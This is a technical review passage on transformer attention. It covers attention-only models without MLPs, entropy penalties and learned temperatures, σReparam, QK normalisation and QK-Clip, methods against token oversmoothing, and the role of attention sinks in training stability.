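The MLPs hold about 57 million of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters, and none of these expand what the model can compute once the MLPs are linear. A fairer test of whether a transformer needs MLPs would put the same number of parameters into attention.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising*, trained models that come close to this. Their architecture has attention and skip connections but no MLPs. They derive it from a model of token vectors in which each token lies near one of several low-dimensional subspaces, with some noise in the directions of the others. Each layer is one step of an algorithm that moves the tokens closer to their subspaces:

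$$X' = X + \eta\sum_k A_k\,X\,U_kU_k^\top, \qquad A_k = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(XU_kU_k^\top X^\top\right).$$

The columns of $U_k$ are an orthonormal basis for subspace $k$, so multiplying by $U_kU_k^\top$ keeps only the part of a token that lies in that subspace. Each head uses $U_k$ as its query, key and value matrix and $U_k^\top$ as its output matrix. In practice the subspaces are unknown, so the network learns a separate set of matrices for each layer.

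Wang and colleagues prove that every layer multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by $1+\eta\tau$. If $\eta\tau = 0.3$, the ratio grows about 23-fold over 12 layers. For the proof, they replace softmax with a version that sets every weight above $\tau$ to $\tau$ and all the others to zero. Since $\tau$ is more than one half, at most one weight per token can be nonzero, and under the theorem's assumptions it is the token's weight on itself.

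The attention matrix is then a multiple of the identity for the tokens of that subspace. Like the identity matrix in the earlier three-token example, it keeps tokens distinct by passing no information between them. The layer only amplifies the part of each token that lies in its own subspace. The result therefore doesn't explain how attention can combine information from different tokens without making them alike.

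The experiments used ordinary softmax, and the practical design also allows LayerNorm before attention, so the experiments don't test whether the architecture can train without normalisation. Wang and colleagues trained language models on OpenWebText and evaluated them on other datasets without further training. They also tried a version with ordinary attention, which has separate query, key, value and output weights. LAMBADA, in the last column, tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

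| Model | Parameters | WikiText loss | Penn Treebank loss | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 4.13 | 5.75 | 0.40 |
| No MLPs, ordinary attention | 122 million | 4.19 | 5.52 | 0.38 |
| No MLPs, shared weights | 102 million | 4.65 | 6.03 | 0.25 |
| No MLPs, shared weights | 182 million | 4.22 | 5.08 | 0.29 |

With ordinary attention and almost the same number of parameters as GPT-2, the model without MLPs had a WikiText loss only 0.06 higher, or 6% higher perplexity. It did better than GPT-2 on Penn Treebank. Wang and colleagues describe the model as identical to GPT-2 apart from the missing MLPs, but GPT-2 small without its MLPs would have only about 68 million parameters, so the model must have more or wider attention layers.

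The comparison suggests that much of the 26% increase in Jha and Reagen's experiment reflects lost capacity, which additional attention can largely replace. The evidence is indirect because the two groups used different data and training settings. Each additional attention layer also slows private inference by adding softmax operations, which are slow to compute on encrypted data.

Wang and colleagues conclude that MLPs contribute "only marginal performance gains", but their image results are less favourable. On ImageNet, their model with ordinary attention reached 69.5% accuracy with 15 million parameters, while a vision transformer reached 72.4% with 22 million. Their version with shared weights reached 71.7% with 22 million, while CRATE, an earlier architecture based on similar principles, reached 79.5% with 39 million. Differences in size may explain part of these gaps. In the language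 experiments, the model with MLPs also learned faster.

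## Regularisers and constraints that keep attention between the extremes

Jha and Reagen stabilised their softmax-only model by rescaling its MLPs, but 40–45% of its heads still had entropies in the top quarter of the range. They then added a penalty that pushes each head towards an intermediate entropy. This reversed at most about a third of the increase in perplexity that came from making the model softmax-only. Other researchers have limited the attention scores to prevent the opposite extreme, one-hot attention. These limits have made training more stable, but nearly one-hot attention is common in large language models and may be useful.

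### A target entropy for each head

Jha and Reagen first give the model direct control over the sharpness of its attention. In each head, they divide the scores of query $i$ by a learned temperature $t_i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_j/(t_i\sqrt{d_k})\big)}{\sum_k \exp\!\big(q_i\cdot k_k/(t_i\sqrt{d_k})\big)}.$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the attention weights, and one below 1 sharpens them. Each head has a separate temperature for each position, so a model with 144 heads and 128 token positions has 18,432 temperatures. They stay fixed after training, so they add no nonlinear operation to private inference.

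The penalty compares a head's entropy $E$ with a target, which is a learned fraction $\theta$ of the maximum entropy $\log T$:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases}(E-\theta\log T)^2 & \text{if } |E-\theta\log T| > \gamma\log T\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Heads can differ from their targets within the margin $\gamma$ without penalty. The total loss is the ordinary prediction loss plus a small weight $\lambda$ times the average penalty over heads and layers.

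For 128 tokens the maximum entropy is 4.85. With $\theta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.2$, the target is 2.43 and entropies from 1.46 to 3.40 incur no penalty. A query that attends evenly to 20 tokens has an entropy of 3.0, which is within this range. One that attends evenly to about 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6, which is 2.17 above the target and incurs a penalty of 4.73. Under a causal mask, only queries near the end of the sequence can reach 4.6, and the average entropy over all of a head's queries can't exceed 3.88, which would incur a penalty of 2.1.

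The penalty jumps from 0 to 0.94 at the edge of the free range, but gradient descent uses only the slope, which is zero inside the range and substantial just outside it. The penalty therefore pushes a head's entropy only as far as the edge of the range.

Training can also reduce the penalty by moving the target. The prediction loss doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the only gradient $\theta$ receives moves the target towards the head's current entropy. For a head whose entropy is stuck at 3.88, raising $\theta$ from 0.5 to 0.6 removes the penalty without changing the attention. Jha and Reagen found that the learned targets varied widely between heads, and took this as a sign that the penalty adapts to each head's role. But the targets would also vary if each had drifted towards its head's existing entropy.

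The strength of the penalty is hard to judge from the weight $\lambda=10^{-5}$ that they used for the code dataset. In their written algorithm, an average penalty of 1 would add only 0.00001 to a prediction loss of about 1.2. But their published code applies the penalty to each query and sums it over all positions and sequences, so with 32 sequences of 128 tokens, the same average would add 0.04. In that version, the first four tokens of a sequence are penalised whatever they attend to, because even uniform attention over four tokens has an entropy of only 1.39.

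### What the penalty achieved

Together, the temperatures and penalty nearly eliminated entropic overload. With $\gamma=0.2$, only three of the 144 heads remained in the top quarter of the entropy range. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.3 increased this to nine, so the margin affected the heads as intended.

The perplexities improved in every setting, though by varying amounts. Languini is the dataset of books from the earlier comparison.

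| Dataset and training tokens | Layers | Sequence length | Full model | Softmax-only | With temperatures and penalty | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 2.1 billion | 12 | 128 | 2.69 | 3.48 | 3.21 | 19% |
| Code, 2.1 billion | 12 | 256 | 2.35 | 3.03 | 2.92 | 24% |
| Code, 2.1 billion | 18 | 128 | 2.56 | 3.24 | 3.13 | 22% |
| Languini, 1.2 billion | 12 | 512 | 25.71 | 33.77 | 31.54 | 23% |
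| Languini, 2.4 billion | 12 | 512 | 23.32 | 30.82 | 28.70 | 23% |
| Languini, 4.8 billion | 12 | 512 | 21.29 | 28.59 | 26.55 | 25% |

The largest improvement, 7.8%, is in the first row. With longer sequences or more layers on the same code dataset, the improvement is about 3.5%. On Languini it is 7%, but training on 4.8 billion tokens instead of 1.2 billion didn't narrow the gap to the full model. Jha and Reagen also applied the method to the 12-layer model with half of its MLPs removed, which lowered the perplexity from 3.54 to 3.25.

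Overload almost disappeared, but about two-thirds of the gap in the first row remained. This fits the earlier evidence that most of the loss comes from making the MLPs linear.

The penalty may not explain even the third that the method recovered. Jha and Reagen describe the 7.8% as an improvement on the model with temperatures, but they list the 3.48 baseline without temperatures and report no run with temperatures alone. The temperatures could have a large effect by themselves because they start at 0.01, which multiplies every score by 100. Without LayerNorm, the tokens entering the first layer are so small that its scores initially vary by only about 0.0003. Multiplying them by 100 still leaves attention nearly uniform, but each update to the query and key weights then changes the attention 100 times as much. Enlarging the scores had also helped Noci and colleagues' translation models without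 normalisation. Training the same model with learned temperatures and $\lambda=0$ would show whether the penalty adds anything.

Rank collapse can also happen at an intermediate entropy. If every query attends evenly to the same 11 tokens, the entropy is 2.40 and the penalty is zero, but all the rows of the attention matrix are identical, so a layer without skip connections would make all the tokens identical too. Jha and Reagen's model has skip connections to prevent this, so their penalty only has to control how widely each head attends.

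### Controlling the growth of the query and key weights

Against one-hot attention, the usual approach is to control the scores rather than to penalise low entropy. Zhai and colleagues justify this with a lower bound on entropy. Let $\sigma$ be the largest singular value of the query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ times the largest singular value of $XX^\top$, divided by $\sqrt{d_k}$ if the scores are. Then every row of the attention matrix satisfies

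$$\mathrm{Ent}(A_i) \ge \log\big(1+(T-1)\beta\big) + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{T(T-1)}\,\beta}{1+(T-1)\beta}, \qquad \beta = e^{-\sigma\sqrt{T/(T-1)}}.$$

For 128 tokens, the lower bound on attention entropy is 4.79 at $\sigma=2$, 2.90 at $\sigma=5$ and 0.06 at $\sigma=10$. Some inputs and weights reach this bound exactly, so entropy can collapse quickly once the weights start to grow.

Most inputs are far from this worst case. A newly initialised GPT-2 head attends almost uniformly to 128 unrelated, normalised tokens, but $\sigma$ is well over 50, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. We can use the bound to identify a quantity worth controlling, but not to predict when a real model will collapse.

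Their method, σReparam, rewrites every weight matrix in the network as

$$\hat W = \frac{g}{\lVert W\rVert_2}\,W,$$

where $\lVert W\rVert_2$ is the largest singular value and $g$ is a learned number that usually starts at 1. The largest singular value of $\hat W$ is then simply $g$. Spectral normalisation, which Jha and Reagen tried in their MLPs, is the special case with $g$ fixed at 1. Since $g$ can grow, σReparam doesn't rule out one-hot attention, but it slows the approach. Under Adam, $g$ changes by roughly the learning rate at each step. An ordinary 768-by-768 matrix can change much faster. If signal and noise contribute equally to its gradient, Zhai and colleagues' estimate implies that one step has a largest singular value of at least 20 times the learning rate.

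Zhai and colleagues tested σReparam on ViT-Base with eight combinations of learning rate, batch size and warmup. The standard model diverged in seven of them. With σReparam and no LayerNorm, all eight converged, to an average ImageNet accuracy of 81.4%. At the default settings, the σReparam model reached 82.2%, compared with 81.8% for the standard one. It still reached 81.9% without warmup, weight decay or an Adam-type optimiser. With $g$ fixed at 1, accuracy was only 69.8%. Jha and Reagen saw a similar effect when they applied spectral normalisation to the query and key weights. A hard limit on the weights can therefore stabilise training but greatly reduce performance.

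On language modelling, σReparam with a little weight decay also made LayerNorm unnecessary in a 32-layer model with skip connections. Its validation perplexity on WikiText-103 was 17.9, against 18.1 for a Post-LN model. But the Post-LN model had shown no entropy collapse. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the causal mask makes collapse less likely. The mask alone can't prevent it, since Jha and Reagen's softmax-only model had one and still collapsed.

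### Does preventing entropy collapse make training stable?

English-to-German translation was the clearest test, because Zhai and colleagues trained models of increasing depth with three random seeds each. They compared Post-LN with DeepNorm, a version of Post-LN that gives the skip connections more weight and initialises the branches with smaller weights. The table gives the number of failed runs out of three, followed by the average test BLEU of the successful ones.

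| Encoder and decoder layers | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 each | 0; 27.8 | 0; 27.8 | 0; 27.9 | 0; 27.7 |
| 18 each | 1; 29.0 | 0; 28.7 | 0; 29.2 | 0; 28.6 |
| 50 each | 3 | 0; 28.5 | 0; 29.2 | 0; 28.3 |
| 100 each | 3 | 3 | 2; 29.2 | 0; 28.0 |

Very deep transformers can fail through vanishing gradients or attention entropy collapse, and a method that prevents one may not prevent the other. At 18 layers, the failed Post-LN run had healthy gradients but its attention entropy collapsed, and σReparam prevented the failure. At 50 layers, the Post-LN model's gradients also vanished, and σReparam fixed both problems. At 100 layers, the Post-LN model's gradients vanished even with σReparam, whereas DeepNorm prevented vanishing gradients but not entropy collapse. Only the model that used both DeepNorm and σReparam trained reliably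 at that depth.

Stable training also didn't make extra depth useful. The best scores with σReparam came at 18 layers, and the DeepNorm models that trained without σReparam scored slightly better.

To test whether sharp attention causes unstable training, Zhai and colleagues multiplied all the attention scores of a ViT-Base model by 10 partway through training. When they did this at epoch 10, during warmup, entropy fell to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, though with lower final accuracy. The early intervention, but not the late one, also raised the largest curvature of the loss above the level at which gradient steps become unstable.

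This shows that suddenly sharpening attention can destabilise training, but low entropy may not be the cause, because multiplying the scores by 10 also makes the outputs more sensitive to the query and key weights. Zhai and colleagues leave the causal question open. One of their 50-layer DeepNorm models recovered from a brief entropy collapse, so low entropy doesn't always lead to divergence.

They also found that entropy collapse tends to come with large gradients. This can happen even though the softmax derivative is zero for one-hot attention. Most queries in a collapsed head attend almost entirely to one key and pass back almost no gradient. But a query whose two highest-scoring keys are nearly tied still has a large softmax derivative, and its gradient grows with the norm of the key vectors, which is large in a head with large scores. A small change in the weights can then switch that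 query from one token to the other.

### Normalising and clipping the scores

QK normalisation limits the scores directly, by giving every query and key the same length before their product. If RMSNorm does this without a learned scale, each vector has length $\sqrt{d_k}$, and so

$$\left|\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right| \le \sqrt{d_k}.$$

For heads with 64 dimensions, every score lies between −8 and 8. This allows nearly one-hot attention in short sequences. If one key scores 8 and 127 others score 0, that key gets 96% of the attention. In a sequence of 128,000 tokens where all the other keys score 0, it would get only about 2%. A fixed limit could therefore make attention too uniform in long sequences, unless the model learns a larger scale.

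The Gemma 3 language models use QK normalisation, and *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) adopted it for its experiments. According to that paper, QK normalisation addresses a problem in which the largest score grows steadily, often nearly linearly, during training, making attention too peaked and causing gradient spikes. QK normalisation does not make up for a missing skip connection, however, since Ji and colleagues' skipless model stalled even with it.

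QK-Clip leaves the attention formula alone and changes the weights only when a score gets too large. Suppose a head's largest score $S_{\max}$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. After the optimiser's update, QK-Clip rescales the weights so that

$$W_{QK} \;\to\; \frac{\tau}{S_{\max}}\,W_{QK}.$$

For example, if the threshold is 100 and the largest score is 400, halving both the query and key weights reduces that score to 100. The large language model Kimi K2 (2025) was trained with this threshold and the Muon optimiser.

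QK-Clip with a limit of 100 stops attention scores from growing indefinitely, which can cause very large gradients and numerical overflow. It doesn't stop attention from becoming nearly one-hot, because even among 128,000 tokens, a score 14 higher than all the others is enough to attract 90% of the attention.

Very large attention scores aren't always a sign of trouble. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a largest score of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working language model in which more than 25 heads had scores above 100. During fine-tuning, the largest score stayed within 1% of its starting value with AdamW and both versions of Muon, so QK-Clip had no growth to stop.

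Clipping the scores also doesn't prevent every kind of instability. *Musec* (2026) trained a medium-sized GPT-style model with Muon at three learning rates. At the highest, Muon diverged both with and without QK-Clip because the updates themselves were too large. *Musec* instead limits the singular values of the momentum, the running average of past gradients from which Muon computes its update. Training then converged even with the loosest limit tested, although the looser limits allowed some spikes in the loss.

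### Keeping the tokens different

Methods aimed at rank collapse act on the tokens, since no entropy target can guarantee that they stay distinct. Researchers who work on this problem usually call it oversmoothing. NeuTRENO, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a term to the output of each attention layer:

$$\mathrm{Attn}(X_l) = A_lV_l + \lambda\,(V_1 - V_l),$$

where $V_1$ holds the value vectors from the first layer and $V_l$ those of the current one. They derive it by treating attention as one step of gradient descent on a measure of how much the tokens differ, which explains why attention makes them alike. Adding a penalty for moving away from the first layer's values produces the extra term. So the penalty shapes the architecture and never enters the training loss.

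Unlike an ordinary skip connection, this term can separate tokens that have already become identical, because the first layer's values still differ. Suppose the first layer's value vectors are $(4,0,0)$, $(0,4,0)$ and $(0,0,4)$, and by some later layer all three have become $(\tfrac43,\tfrac43,\tfrac43)$. With $\lambda=0.6$, that layer returns $(2.93,0.53,0.53)$, $(0.53,2.93,0.53)$ and $(0.53,0.53,2.93)$. The differences between tokens return to 60% of their original size, and the mean cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.37. Nguyen and colleagues reported better results than ordinary transformers on image classification, image segmentation and language modelling. Their models also had skip connections, so we can't tell from these results whether NeuTRENO could replace skip connections.

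The most direct penalty adds the similarity between tokens to the training loss. For vision transformers, Gong and colleagues (2021) used the average absolute cosine between pairs of image patches in the last layer:

$$\frac{1}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{|x_i\cdot x_j|}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert x_j\rVert}.$$

Like the query and key gradients, the gradient of this penalty shrinks as tokens collapse. The slope of the cosine is zero when two vectors point in the same direction, so the penalty can keep tokens apart but can't separate identical ones. It also discourages similarity that the data may justify, such as between two patches of clear sky.

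Token Graying and the correction in *Mind the Gap* likewise reduce how much the tokens' shared component dominates, without adding a term to the loss. None of these methods constrains attention entropy, so a layer that keeps its tokens distinct may still have one-hot attention.

### When one-hot attention is useful

A uniform head can still compute an average, and a one-hot head can copy one token. Trained language models also have many nearly one-hot heads that put most of their attention on the first token of the sequence, which is often a marker that carries no meaning. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that this pattern, called an attention sink, protects deep models from mixing their tokens too much.

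The value vector of the first token tends to have a very small norm, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the token it is updating. The skip connection then carries that token forward nearly unchanged. One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. Its attention entropy is low in both cases, and both patterns are useful.

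A sink therefore resembles the scaled branches that Noci and colleagues needed to keep tokens distinct. If the first token's value is close to zero and it takes 91% of the attention, the head's output shrinks to about 9% of its usual size, which is roughly the branch scaling factor $1/\sqrt L$ for a network of 126 layers. Unlike that factor, a sink can depend on the input, so the head's output can grow again when it is useful.

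Attending to the first token limits mixing in an ordinary transformer only because of the skip connection. Without one, a layer whose heads all attend to the first token replaces every token with the same vector, as in the second matrix of the three-token example, so rank collapses immediately.

Barbero and colleagues support their argument with a bound on how much a change in one token can affect another. The bound sums the products of attention weights along every path between the two tokens, so moving attention to the first token lowers the bound. It grows with depth, the number of heads and sequence length, so they expected more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

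Both predictions held. In Llama 3.1, the share of heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average was 46% with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. In models of about 120 million parameters trained on sequences of different lengths, essentially no sinks formed at 128 tokens, and sinks became much more common as the length increased.

Their direct test of mixing is less convincing. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and found that the change spread further through the other tokens when they removed the initial marker. But removing a marker that was always present during a model's training can damage the model in other ways. In one of their own small models, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The wider spread could be a result of that damage.

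Their experiments also don't establish that sinks are necessary. The small models they trained differed in how they treated the first token and document boundaries. With a looser threshold of 30% of the attention, the share of heads with sinks ranged from 28% to 91% across these models, yet their validation losses all lay between 2.67 and 2.70. At this size, a model with few sinks predicted text as well as one with many, though sinks may matter more in models with over 100 layers.

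The risk of penalising low entropy depends on sequence length. Jha and Reagen's penalty applies both above and below a target entropy, so it also discourages sinks. With their margin and a target of half the maximum, a head that puts 90% of its attention on the first of 128 tokens and spreads the rest evenly has an entropy of 0.81 and receives a penalty of 2.6. This probably does little harm at 128 tokens, the length used in most of their experiments, because sinks hardly form. Their results can't show how the same penalty would affect a model trained on sequences of thousands of tokens, where a fixed target could force many heads to mix tokens that they would otherwise keep separate. The learned targets reduce this risk because they can fall to match the low entropy of a head with a sink.

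QK-Clip is less likely than a penalty on one-hot attention to stop a head from switching off. Although the Qwen heads with scores above 100 are sink heads, a head can keep nearly all its attention on the first token with far smaller scores. Gated attention, which *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites as a way to avoid sinks, multiplies a head's output by a learned gate. The gate can switch the head off whatever the entropy of its attention, so a penalty on one-hot attention would no longer prevent this.
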